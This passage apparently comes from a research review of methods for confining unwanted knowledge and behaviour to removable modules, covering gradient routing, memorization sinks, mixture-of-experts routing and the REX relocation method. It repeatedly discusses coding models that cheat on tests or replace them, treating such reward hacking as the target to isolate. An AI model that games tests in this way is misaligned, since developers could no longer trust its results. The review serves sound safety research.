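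The second step fails if the module doesn't run on unlabelled examples. Cloud, Turner and colleagues saw this with DEMix, an older method that gives each type of data its own expert and runs only that expert on that data. Unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for other stories, which learned about forests from them, so removing the forest expert achieved nothing unless every forest story had a label.

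#### How much are labels worth?

The two-pathway model gives a rough idea of how labels compare with a head start. In a new invented example, a module and a retained pathway each have two layers, start with an output of 0.01 and must together produce 1. Labelled examples update only the module, and unlabelled ones update both. If a share q of the examples have labels, the retained pathway grows at 1 − q times the module's percentage rate, which gives

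retained output / 0.01 = (module output / 0.01)^(1 − q)

The two outputs must also add up to 1, so the leakage is:

| Share of examples with labels | Leakage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% |

With half the examples unlabelled, the module still does about 90 per cent of the learning, because its lead over the retained pathway grows throughout training. Without labels, the module would have to start about 9.5 times as strong as that pathway to get the same result.

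#### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues estimated how many unwanted tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to match the unwanted knowledge left in the masked model after ablation. They divided this by the number of unlabelled unwanted tokens in the masked model's training data. Filtering always has a leakage of 1 by this measure, because the model learns normally from every unwanted example that the filter misses.

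In one run on the bilingual stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of these two counts, was about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

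These figures may be somewhat too low. Ablation can make a model assign almost no probability to Spanish words, so it seems less capable in Spanish than it is. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting each token's overall probability after training, but not when they measured leakage.

#### Where do unlabelled examples send their gradients?

Shilov and colleagues examined the mechanism more directly by removing all the masks from a trained bilingual model and computing its gradients on new stories. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change, because the module is much smaller than the retained part. By this measure, Spanish stories mainly affected the module and English stories the retained part. The module also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

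The separation was weaker in the retained part, where Spanish produced gradients almost as large as English did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter as well as their size, but did not test this.

The model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so masks had sent every Spanish story to the module from the first step. The result shows that localization can sustain itself once labels have established it, but not that a weak seed could establish it without masks. A closer test would switch off the masks early in training and check whether the module went on to learn most of the behaviour.

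#### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested whether absorption is useful in practice by removing the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. For unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules, while filtering and the adapter method treated it as general text.

GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 after ablation, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. GRAM needed some changes to work well in this setting, including modules about an eighth of their usual size.

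Half the data was unlabelled, so most training steps on a specialist subject could also have changed the core. The low ratio is therefore strong evidence that the labels affected where the network learned from unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but did not test the mechanism directly. The labelled half also kept reinforcing each module until the end of training, which a seed cannot do.

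Cloud, Turner and colleagues describe an older method that is closer to seeding. It finds the part of a trained network responsible for a skill, copies that part into an untrained network, and then trains the new network normally. This could lead an image classifier to recognize objects by shape instead of texture. Suitable starting weights can therefore influence what a network learns without any masks, although the copied part, unlike a seed made from a single direction, could already perform the skill.

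### Labels for sources

Some methods use labels that don't identify anything as unwanted. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to stop language models from memorizing repeated texts while still learning from them. They first tried gradient masking, in which repeated stories updated one set of neurons and all other stories updated the rest. The model learned general language more slowly than an ordinary one, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories made the model worse still.

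A simplified network shows how the second problem arises. The memorization neurons contribute to the output during training, so they change the error from which the other neurons learn. The two groups adapt to each other even though separate examples update them. The shared error makes absorption possible, but it can also make the retained part depend on the module.

GRAM shows the same effect and a way to limit it. When a randomly chosen module was active for every general batch, the core scored only 0.79 on general text after all the modules were removed. When a randomly chosen module was active for about half of the general batches, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

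In the memorization sinks method, each text has an identification number that switches on a fixed subset of special neurons, called sinks, whenever the text appears. The shared neurons are always on and learn from every text. They tend to forget a text's exact wording between repeats because other texts keep changing them. The text's sinks change less often, so they retain the wording and leave less error for the shared neurons to correct.

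In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorized stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new stories was about as good as with ordinary training. In a smaller model, the loss on memorized stories with the sinks removed began to rise late in training. This suggests that the shared neurons were losing wording they had learned earlier, so leakage early in training may not be permanent.

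The method depends on numbering repeats of the same text consistently. It still worked when up to 10 per cent of repeats had the wrong number, but at 50 per cent it no longer isolated the memorized text well.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied the idea to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons were always active, and each article's title selected 100 more from a pool of 8,000. Two articles typically shared only one or two of these extra neurons. To remove an article, they ran the model with the extra neurons of the most similar other article instead.

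Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.0 per cent, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model.

Nobody masked the shared neurons' gradients here or had to specify which facts belonged to only one article. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the sinks learn those facts first, which leaves little training pressure on the shared neurons to learn them, and the shared neurons gradually lose what they had already learned. This is good evidence that a module can keep the rest of a large network from learning something without gradient masks. But the sinks keep their advantage throughout training because they run only for particular articles, and a seeded module that runs on every example lacks that protection.

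Sources are also easier to identify than behaviours. Every article has a title, but a coding model may cheat on any problem, and the problem's number can't be used to tell whether it did.

Shielding alone may also give weaker separation than masks. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues included a version of selective gradient masking that closely resembles memorization sinks. This version preserved other subjects better than the full method, but at equal performance on those subjects, it removed less knowledge of biology.

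### Splitting the prompt

Labels can also control which information reaches each part of a network. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in text-to-image models. A model can learn useful things about light and texture from a picture of a rifle on sand, even if developers don't want it to draw rifles, so the method splits each prompt in two. "An assault rifle" goes to an unsafe branch, and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared branch. If the object is acceptable, its description goes to a safe branch instead of the unsafe one. After training, developers delete the unsafe branch.

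In a small test of this method with handwritten digits, the safe digits 0 to 4 were always thin, while the unsafe digits 5 to 9 could be thin or thick. The model learned to draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, and could not draw 5 to 9 once the unsafe branch was removed.

On a collection of about a million photographs, Sundara Rajan and colleagues treated dogs and related animals as safe and everything else as unsafe. An image classifier checked whether the generated pictures showed the requested object:

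| Model | Safe objects | Unsafe objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 83% | 56% |
| Trained only on safe images | 79% | 0% |
| Split prompts, unsafe branch removed | 91% | 0% |
| Separate attention weights, prompts not split | 44% | 1% |
| Separate MLP weights, prompts not split | 85% | 1% |

The last two rows show that unsafe objects could be removed without splitting the prompts, using only labels on whole images to select which weights to use. But one of these versions was much worse at drawing safe objects, so splitting the prompts can matter for keeping useful knowledge. No version tested separation without image labels or split prompts, the situation closest to seeding.

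The coding equivalent would be to separate the lines that replace the tests from the rest of an attempt. The retained part of the network could then learn from useful code in an answer that also cheats, but a program would have to find the lines that replace the tests in every attempt.

### When labels are wrong

Accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. In gradient routing, false alarms like these send useful examples to a module that developers will later delete.

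wassname believed that earlier studies had not tested false alarms, but Shilov and colleagues did so with the bilingual stories, where they varied both the share of Spanish that the labels caught and the share of English they wrongly flagged. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every combination, unless the labels caught all of it. Its advantage was greatest when they caught 40 to 80 per cent.

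Masking usually preserved English less well than filtering, but the difference shrank as the labels got worse, because filtering also loses the examples it wrongly flags. These results suggest that routing can tolerate some false alarms. However, a tenth of the English stories were always correctly labelled harmless, and a developer with a poor classifier might not have such a reliable set.

The labelling errors in these tests were also random. Roland and colleagues leave open what happens when the errors depend on the content. For example, a judge of programming attempts would probably catch obvious test tampering and miss subtler tricks. If the subtle tricks used different features from the obvious ones, the module might not reduce the training error on them, and the retained part would learn them. Random gaps in the labels avoid this problem because they leave the module some labelled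 examples of every trick.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Most of these experiments trained models from scratch and removed knowledge of a subject. Reward hacking usually appears later, when developers train a finished language model with reinforcement learning. By then, the model already has many of the features that a hack uses, such as an understanding of how test functions work. Masks affect only what the model has yet to learn, so they cannot move these existing features into the module.

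Ward and colleagues used gradient routing at this stage, but cheating also fell considerably in their control run, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect came from routing.

Scale is another limit. Shilov and colleagues worked with models of at most 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. Roland and colleagues reached 5 billion parameters but also relied on prediction loss. They do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. They also say that Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied this research to its production models.

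## Does an expert's starting point decide what it specializes in?

Gradient routing needs labels to decide which parameters learn from each example. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also sends different inputs to different parameters, but its router learns to do this without labels. If an expert's starting weights determined which inputs the router learned to send it, a seed could give a module a lasting advantage.

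Simplified theory supports the idea that an expert's starting point decides what it specializes in. In real language models, routing settles early in training, and one experiment suggests that pushing an expert towards a subject early on can have a lasting effect. But experts that specialize without such a push seem to divide text by vocabulary and topic more than by behaviour, and most mixture-of-experts (MoE) training includes a penalty that discourages reserving an expert for something rare.

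### Experts that start at random

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, asked why experts become different at all, since they have the same structure and train in the same way. They analysed an artificial task in which every example belongs to one of several clusters and the right answer is either +1 or −1. Each example is a set of patches, like pieces of a picture:

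- One patch contains a vector that identifies the cluster.
- One contains the cluster's answer vector, multiplied by +1 or −1 to give the right answer.
- One is a decoy, the answer vector of a different cluster with a random sign.
- The rest are noise.

A network needs to use an example's cluster to tell the answer from the decoy. A single network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores can't do this. Chen and colleagues proved that such a network gets at most 87.5 per cent of examples right when the decoy is as strong as the answer. An expert that responds only to the answer vector of cluster 1 avoids this problem as long as the router sends it only examples from that cluster.

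The experts start with small random weights and the router starts at zero. During training, random noise added to the router's scores spreads the examples almost evenly over the experts at first. Learning then happens in two stages:

1. **Exploration.** The router hardly changes. Each expert becomes good at one cluster, the one whose answer vector had the largest overlap with any of the expert's neurons at the start.
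2. **Router learning.** The router learns to recognize each cluster and send its examples to an expert that is good at it.

The starting weights therefore determine each expert's subject before the router has learned anything.

#### Why nonlinear experts matter

Small differences at the start grow because of the experts' nonlinear neurons, which output the cube of their input. If a neuron's overlap with an answer vector is z, the slope of z³ is 3z², so early in training the overlap grows roughly as

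dz/dt ∝ z²

This is the same kind of growth as in the three-layer pathway of the neural race, where the gap in 1/a stayed constant. Suppose a neuron's overlaps z with two answer vectors start at 0.020 and 0.015. The values of 1/z are then 50 and 66.7, a gap of 16.7. Because this gap stays constant, the second overlap is only 1/17.7, or about 0.06, when the first reaches 1. The first overlap has gone from one third larger than the second to almost 18 times as large.

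With linear neurons, the growth rate doesn't depend on z, so all the overlaps grow by the same amount and the experts remain similar. Chen and colleagues tested this with four clusters and eight experts. They measured how mixed each expert's examples were with an entropy that is 0 if every expert receives a single cluster and 1.39 if every expert receives all four equally:

| Model | Test accuracy | Entropy of routing |
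|---|---|---|
| One linear network | 68.7% | – |
| One nonlinear network | 79.5% | – |
| Eight linear experts | 93.0% | 1.30 |
| Eight nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.10 |

The linear experts could in principle have solved the task as well as the nonlinear ones, but training did not lead them there.

The equation also implies that the sign of a seed matters. Since z² is never negative, a positive overlap grows while a negative one shrinks towards zero. Flipping the seed's sign makes no difference to a linear adapter with B at zero, but a cubic expert would lose its head start.

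#### Rival experts

A developer could seed an expert in this model by giving one of its neurons a large overlap with the unwanted cluster's answer vector. But with four clusters and seven other experts starting at random, the probability that at least one of them also starts out favouring that cluster is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87 per cent. The router could then send the behaviour to that expert instead.

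One of Chen and colleagues' runs shows how a seeded expert could be left unused. At the start, each of the eight experts received about 2,000 of the 16,000 examples. By the end, four experts had one cluster each and the other four received nothing. To reduce the risk, developers could remove the behaviour direction from every other expert's starting weights, since a zero overlap with that direction doesn't grow in the simplified equation.

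The task is also unusually easy to divide. Its clusters are equally common, their vectors are all at right angles to one another, and each example clearly identifies its cluster. Hacks and honest answers don't divide so neatly. In image experiments by Chen and colleagues, using four experts raised a standard network's accuracy from 88.2 to 92.6 per cent on a task with built-in clusters, but made no real difference on ordinary image classification.

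### The router can carry the assignment

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to tasks where the answer is a number. Each cluster has its own function to learn, and all clusters share another function whose weights add up to zero across clusters. With two clusters, the shared function might have weight +1 in one and −1 in the other. A single network receives opposite corrections from the two clusters, and these cancel out. Kawata and colleagues proved that in some cases of this kind the single network never finds the shared function.

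A mixture of experts can find it. The analysis divides training into phases:

1. The experts train while the router stays at zero. Each begins to specialize in the cluster that its starting weights happened to favour.
2. The router trains on the differences between the experts and learns which clusters to send where.
3. The experts start again from new random weights and train on the examples that the router sends them.
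4. The experts' output weights train last.

The reset before phase 3 isn't strictly necessary, but it stops what the experts learned early from interfering with the shared function. It erases everything the original starting weights contributed to the experts, but each expert still ends up with the cluster it favoured in phase 1 because the router has stored the assignment.

This is another reason to seed the router as well as the expert. Even an expert with random weights could learn a behaviour if the router sends it the relevant tokens from the start.

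The router also can learn only from differences between experts that are large enough to detect. In a simulation with eight experts and two clusters, Kawata and colleagues trained the experts for 3.5 million steps before training the router for 300 steps. They suggest that starting from models trained on different subjects could shorten the experts' initial training, and a strong seed might do the same. But developers of real language models usually train the router and experts together, so the router may begin to favour an expert before that expert's seed has had much effect.

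### How early does routing settle?

Researchers measure this with router saturation, the share of expert choices partway through training that match the finished model's choices on the same text. If a token goes to eight experts partway through training and the finished model also sends it to five of them, its saturation is 62.5 per cent.

*OLMoE* (2024) reports that routing settles early in an open language model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. Saturation, the share of expert choices that match those of the fully trained model, would be 12.5 per cent if choices were random. It reached about 60 per cent in some layers after only 1 per cent of pretraining, or 20 billion tokens, and about 80 per cent after 40 per cent of pretraining. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The highest-scoring expert for each token took longer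 to settle than the group of eight.

Other models show much the same pattern. According to *OLMoE*, routing in an earlier open model, OpenMoE, also settled early. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), router saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps, and most layers had passed 70 per cent by the middle of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found early saturation in models with 158 million and 679 million parameters. Saturation came sooner when the router weighted the experts with a normalized sigmoid instead of the usual softmax, so the speed depends partly on the router's design.

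Adapter experts may behave similarly. *LD-MoLE* (2025) trained a router to choose among LoRA adapters and found that the number of adapters used in each layer hardly changed between the first and tenth passes through the data, although individual tokens may still have switched adapters. However, in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the link between a token's category and its experts formed early but weakened after the eighth pass before settling again.

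Because routing settles early, a seed would have to take effect quickly. But saturation only compares a model with a later version of itself, so it doesn't show whether the starting weights or the first few billion tokens of text determined the routing. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights, and see which experts specialized in which subjects.

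Stable routing also affects what an expert learns. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that routing settled early in all its models, so each expert trained on a small and nearly fixed part of the data. When the data repeated, the MoE models overfitted sooner than ordinary ones. In models that used 80 million parameters per token, MoE performance began to decline at four repetitions, compared with eight for ordinary models, and specialization correlated with overfitting. An expert that repeatedly sees the same few hacks might therefore memorize them instead of learning the general habit. This is less of a concern in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model keeps writing new attempts.

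### When experts start as copies

Developers often build an MoE model from an ordinary (dense) one. In sparse upcycling, they make every expert a copy of the dense model's MLP, add a new router and continue training. This tests what happens when all the experts start out identical.

If two identical experts receive the same tokens with the same router weights, they get the same gradients and stay identical. Only the router can separate them, by sending them different tokens or weighting their outputs differently. *Marco-MoE* (2026) gives this as the reason copied experts struggle to specialize.

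*OLMoE* compared a model trained from scratch with an upcycled one, whose experts started as copies of part of a dense model. The dense model had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and then began to overtake it. The paper also compared its main model, which was trained from scratch, with Mixtral, which was reportedly upcycled. One expert in the first layer of the main model processed almost every token from scientific papers, while Mixtral's experts each received a nearly equal share of every kind of text. Starting from copies is a plausible explanation for Mixtral's even split, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

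Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, tested different starting points directly. Their method copies the dense model's MLP into each expert, picks a random share of each expert's neurons and replaces their weights with random numbers of similar average size and spread. Each expert gets a different selection. They then trained models with eight experts on 500 billion tokens of Japanese, English and code. For the models built from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average scores on 12 tests were:

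| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole model random | 34.5 |
| Identical experts | 37.4 |
| Copies first trained on separate subjects | 38.6 |
| Copied architecture and attention, all expert neurons random | 38.9 |
| Copies with noise added to half of the weights | 39.1 |
| Copies with half of the neurons random | 40.3 |

When the experts started out identical and a penalty balanced their use only across the whole model rather than within each layer, two experts in each layer processed nearly all the tokens. Replacing half the neurons led to separate experts for Japanese, English and code, as did training from scratch.

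The copies first trained on separate subjects are the closest of these to seeding. Nakamura and colleagues trained three copies of the dense model on 100 billion tokens each, one on Japanese, one on English and one on code, and took the eight experts from these and the original. The resulting model initially led the one with identical experts but then learned no faster, and the model with half-random neurons overtook it. So experts with chosen subjects did not train better than experts with random differences. However, average scores don't show whether the Japanese experts kept handling Japanese, which matters more for seeding.

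Besides using random numbers, a developer can make copies differ by splitting the dense model's weights into pieces and giving different pieces to different experts. *SPRI* (2026) does this with a singular value decomposition, the technique behind PiSSA. A developer could in principle choose one expert's pieces according to a behaviour direction, as CorDA does for adapters, but *SPRI* is designed to make experts diverse rather than to assign them subjects.

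### A small lesson before general training

The closest analogue of seeding in an MoE model comes from AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They made four copies of each layer in existing language models and assigned them to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, after four networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one copy per layer. Training had three stages:

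1. **Experts.** They trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers. A language model had labelled each sentence with one of the four subjects, and only the matching expert processed and learned from the tokens in that sentence.
2. **Router.** They froze everything else and trained the router on the same answers. It learned from prediction error, without using the labels.
3. **Everything.** They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and nothing to hold the experts to their subjects.

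The third stage had about 300 times as many examples as the first, so it could easily have erased the division. But in a version built from Llama-3.2-1B, the share of tokens sent to each expert stayed stable throughout that stage. AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed experts one at a time from this model and others. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert, which is the same size, raised it slightly. The effect therefore depended on what the expert had learned, not just on losing a quarter of the layer's parameters.

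This comes close to a test that earlier work on gradient routing left open, in which labels are used to place a behaviour early in training and are then removed. Here the specialization lasted. But a seed computed from 20 pairs of answers would give a much weaker start than these labels, which had already trained the experts and the router to divide the work before general training began.

It is also unclear how much mathematics the other experts had learned. A large drop after removing the logic expert shows that the model relied on it, but a short period of retraining might have restored some of the skill. The router sent most tokens to the language expert in the early layers, although nobody had designed it to, and removing that expert caused large drops on most benchmarks. If a seeded module took on a general role like this, developers couldn't remove it without badly damaging the model.

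Specialization also depended on how the experts were designed. In most MoE models, the experts are only copies of the MLP, and every token passes through the same attention layer. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used this design, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model still specialized as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama and another model with 1.7 billion parameters did not. Two smaller models specialized partly and often sent tokens to the language expert regardless of subject. The researchers got reliable specialization only when they also gave each expert its own attention layer. They have not tested models with more than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the large MoE models that companies use.

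The division reduced ability only slightly. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 34.7 per cent, compared with 36.8 for an ordinary dense model and 30.5 for a model with the same experts and data but no staged training.

### Load balancing works against a reserved expert

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns faster, which makes the router choose it more often. When *OLMoE* trained a model without any correction, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. It later began to use a second, while the others remained almost unused.

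The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty added to the training loss:

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The constant α is usually 0.01. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one. If all four are used equally, every f and P is 0.25, and the penalty before multiplying by α is 1. If one expert is reserved for a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of tokens and the other three receive 33 per cent each, the penalty rises to 1.31. The router can lower this penalty by sending ordinary tokens to the reserved expert.

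In a model with 64 experts, eight of them active for each token, perfectly balanced routing would send each expert 12.5 per cent of the tokens. If 1 per cent of tokens involved hacking and all of them went to the seeded expert, they would make up only 8 per cent of the tokens it processed. The other 92 per cent would be ordinary text, so deleting the expert would also remove whatever it had learned from that text.

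Balancing would cause the opposite problem once hacking became common. If 40 per cent of tokens involved hacking, an expert limited to 12.5 per cent of tokens could process less than a third of them. *Ban&Pick* (2025) describes a similar limit in ordinary training, where the balancing penalty caps how often the router can use any expert, and the cap stays in place for the rest of training after routing settles.

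Even without the penalty, the other experts that process the same token would also learn and would compete with the seeded expert, as pathways do in an ordinary network. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token, so it would learn from every hack.

Developers could leave the reserved expert out of the penalty, or switch the penalty off after pretraining. *OLMoE* tested switching it off. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on example answers gave an average score of 54.0, compared with 52.8 with it, and further training on human preferences gave 57.7, compared with 57.1. Routing stayed about as balanced as before on the fine-tuning data, probably because it had already settled. This is encouraging for steering where reward hacking is learned, since reward hacking usually appears after pretraining. But a seeded expert added at that stage would have to compete with experts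 that the router already used for programming, so its row in the router would need starting values high enough for the router to send it the relevant tokens.

### Do experts specialize in behaviours?

The evidence suggests that experts in ordinary models specialize mostly in particular words and subjects. *OLMoE* examined which tokens went to each expert in one middle layer. One expert handled mainly non-alphabetic symbols and letters from other scripts, another handled place names such as Iran and Lebanon, and others handled religious words, family members, or days of the week and sports. Two experts that often worked together both handled connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore". In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to write than on the one it had just read.

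Watching where tokens go doesn't prove that a model needs an expert for a particular ability. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested for that need by removing experts from Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. For each of six subjects, they chose the 16 of 128 experts that the router favoured most and recorded their predictions. They then blocked those experts in every MoE layer, so the router had to use others. A group counted as a module if blocking it affected its own subject more than blocking 16 random experts did, and affected no other subject by more than a third as much.

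| Experts removed | Rise in loss on their subject | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only the Arabic group passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Spanish and mathematics passed on the raw numbers, and code narrowly failed. The result also depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues scored answers to problems instead of prediction loss, removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on a general reasoning test. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough.

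Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily distinguish, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share much of the same computation. Their evidence comes mainly from one model, and models may differ considerably. When they applied the same routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found a much clearer split between language experts and task experts. They did not test behaviours related to safety.

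Reward hacking probably resembles code more than Arabic, since it has no distinctive script or vocabulary. The run_tests() hack is an unusually favourable case because it involves a recognizable function name, whose tokens a router could learn to send to a seeded expert. But honest answers can define test functions too, so the expert might specialize in writing tests rather than in cheating. If a hack uses other tokens, the router might also send it to experts in the retained part.

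## Can knowledge already in a model be moved into added experts?

Researchers have so far only partly succeeded in moving a model's existing knowledge into added experts. Seeding and gradient routing are meant to control where a network learns something new, but developers often start with a trained model that already contains the knowledge they want to remove. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move such knowledge within three pretrained MoE models. Their method, REX, adds experts that start as copies of the ones most associated with the unwanted subject, then uses labelled text to train the model to rely on the copies for that subject.

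Together, this training and the deletion of the copies lowered one model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The result is still better than that of an earlier attempt, in which Turner and the rest of the gradient routing team couldn't get Expand, Route, Ablate to work on models that had already been trained.

### Choosing which experts to copy

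Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts each, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 experts each. In all three models, the router picks eight experts per token. REX adds eight experts to every layer.

To choose which experts to copy, Jin and colleagues counted how often the router picked each one on hazardous text (about biosecurity or cybersecurity) and on general educational text:

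score = selection frequency on hazardous text − selection frequency on general text

Suppose the router sends 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 3 per cent of general tokens to one expert, and 30 and 28 per cent to another. The first expert scores 9 (12 minus 3) and the second scores 2 (30 minus 28), although the second processes more hazardous text. The calculation is similar to the one for a behaviour direction, but it compares the router's choices instead of activations.

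Each new expert gets a copy of its source's weights, plus a little random noise, and a copy of the source's row in the router. The copied row gives it nearly the same score as its source on every token. If the row were random, the router would send it an arbitrary mix of tokens, and its knowledge of biology would be of little use.

That creates a new problem, because almost nothing leads the router to choose the copy over the original. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes an extreme case where each of 20 experts became 23 near-identical ones. The router tended to pick one expert from each group and neglect the others, so the developers had to add randomness to its choices early in training.

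REX makes only one copy of each source expert and scales the source down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. If the source and its copy receive equal router weights and the source's output is halved, the copy supplies two-thirds of the pair's combined output. The copy therefore starts with a larger output than the source, but not a higher router score.

### Masks and routing losses

The next stage, relocation, trains the experts and routers on a mixture of labelled hazardous and general text. For biology, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 each trained on 164 million hazardous tokens and 109 million general ones. Attention layers and shared experts stayed frozen.

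The first is selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues used when training models from scratch. Here it stops the original experts from learning from hazardous text.

For general text, an activation mask sets the scores of the added experts to minus infinity before the router picks its eight experts, so only the original experts process the text.

Neither mask tells the router what to do with unlabelled text after training. Two extra losses teach it. The first concerns the routing mass m, the share of the eight selected experts' combined weight that belongs to added experts. If a token's added experts have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and the weights of all eight sum to 1, m is 0.3. With the settings for Qwen3.5, a simplified version of the mass loss is

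on hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − m)

on general text: 1 × max(0, m − 0.02)

At m = 0.25, a hazardous token would incur a penalty of 3, which would disappear once m reached 0.75.

The other is a ranking loss. It matters because an expert in ninth place doesn't run at all, however close its score is to the eighth. The usual form of such a loss is

max(0, δ − (score of an expert that should run − score of one that should not))

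The margin δ was 0.1 in all experiments. If the two scores were 0.50 and 0.46, the loss would be 0.06, and it would fall to zero once the gap reached 0.1.

### How much did the copied start contribute?

An even split across all experts would give the added ones 3 per cent of the routing mass in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and 6 per cent in Gemma. Copying gave them 17 to 27 per cent on biology text before any training, several times an even share. But the originals had nearly the same router scores, so they must have begun with a similar share.

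Relocation raised the copies' share to 65–76 per cent, close to the mass loss's targets of 75 per cent for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and 65 per cent for Gemma. On cybersecurity text, where training used only about 7 million hazardous tokens, the share rose from 15–22 per cent to just 35–47 per cent. The final routing therefore seems to depend more on the losses and the amount of training than on initialization.

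In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, the added experts had a learning rate of zero, so they stayed noisy copies throughout relocation while the routers and the original experts changed. Any knowledge of biology in them was there from the start. These copies are closer to the frozen modules described earlier than to a seed that grows during training.

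Jin and colleagues did not test the effect of copying separately, for example by giving randomly initialized experts the same masks and losses. Copying was clearly necessary in the four cases where the added experts were frozen, because frozen random experts would contain no biology knowledge. In the other two cases, the added experts also trained, so random ones might have worked as well.

Experiments on enlarging MoE models for other reasons disagree about how much copying matters. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) reports significantly worse performance when new experts start with random weights than when they start as noisy copies of existing experts. *EMO* (2026) compared copied and random experts when going from 16 to 32 experts. The choice mainly affected the size of a brief rise in the loss, and the random experts soon caught up. Both papers measured the performance of the whole model, so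 neither shows whether a copied expert still handles the same subject as the expert it was copied from.

### What removal takes away

Jin and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions that have four options each. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and subject | Original model | Added experts removed | Removed, then cleaned up | Original model, clean-up only | Cleaned-up model with added experts restored |
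|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 80.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 46.5 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 38.9 |

Guessing scores 25 per cent, so Qwen3.5 started 58.2 points above chance on biology. Relocation and removal together cut that margin by 20.3 points, or about 35 per cent. They cut Gemma's margin by 16 per cent on biology and 10 per cent on cybersecurity. Most of the measured knowledge stayed in the retained part of every model.

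Even these drops may not come entirely from moving knowledge. After removal, the source experts still run at reduced strength. That could lower the scores by itself, because these are the experts the model relied on most distinctively for the subject. Applying the same scaling to the original model, without adding or training anything, would test this, but Jin and colleagues report no such control.

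#### The clean-up

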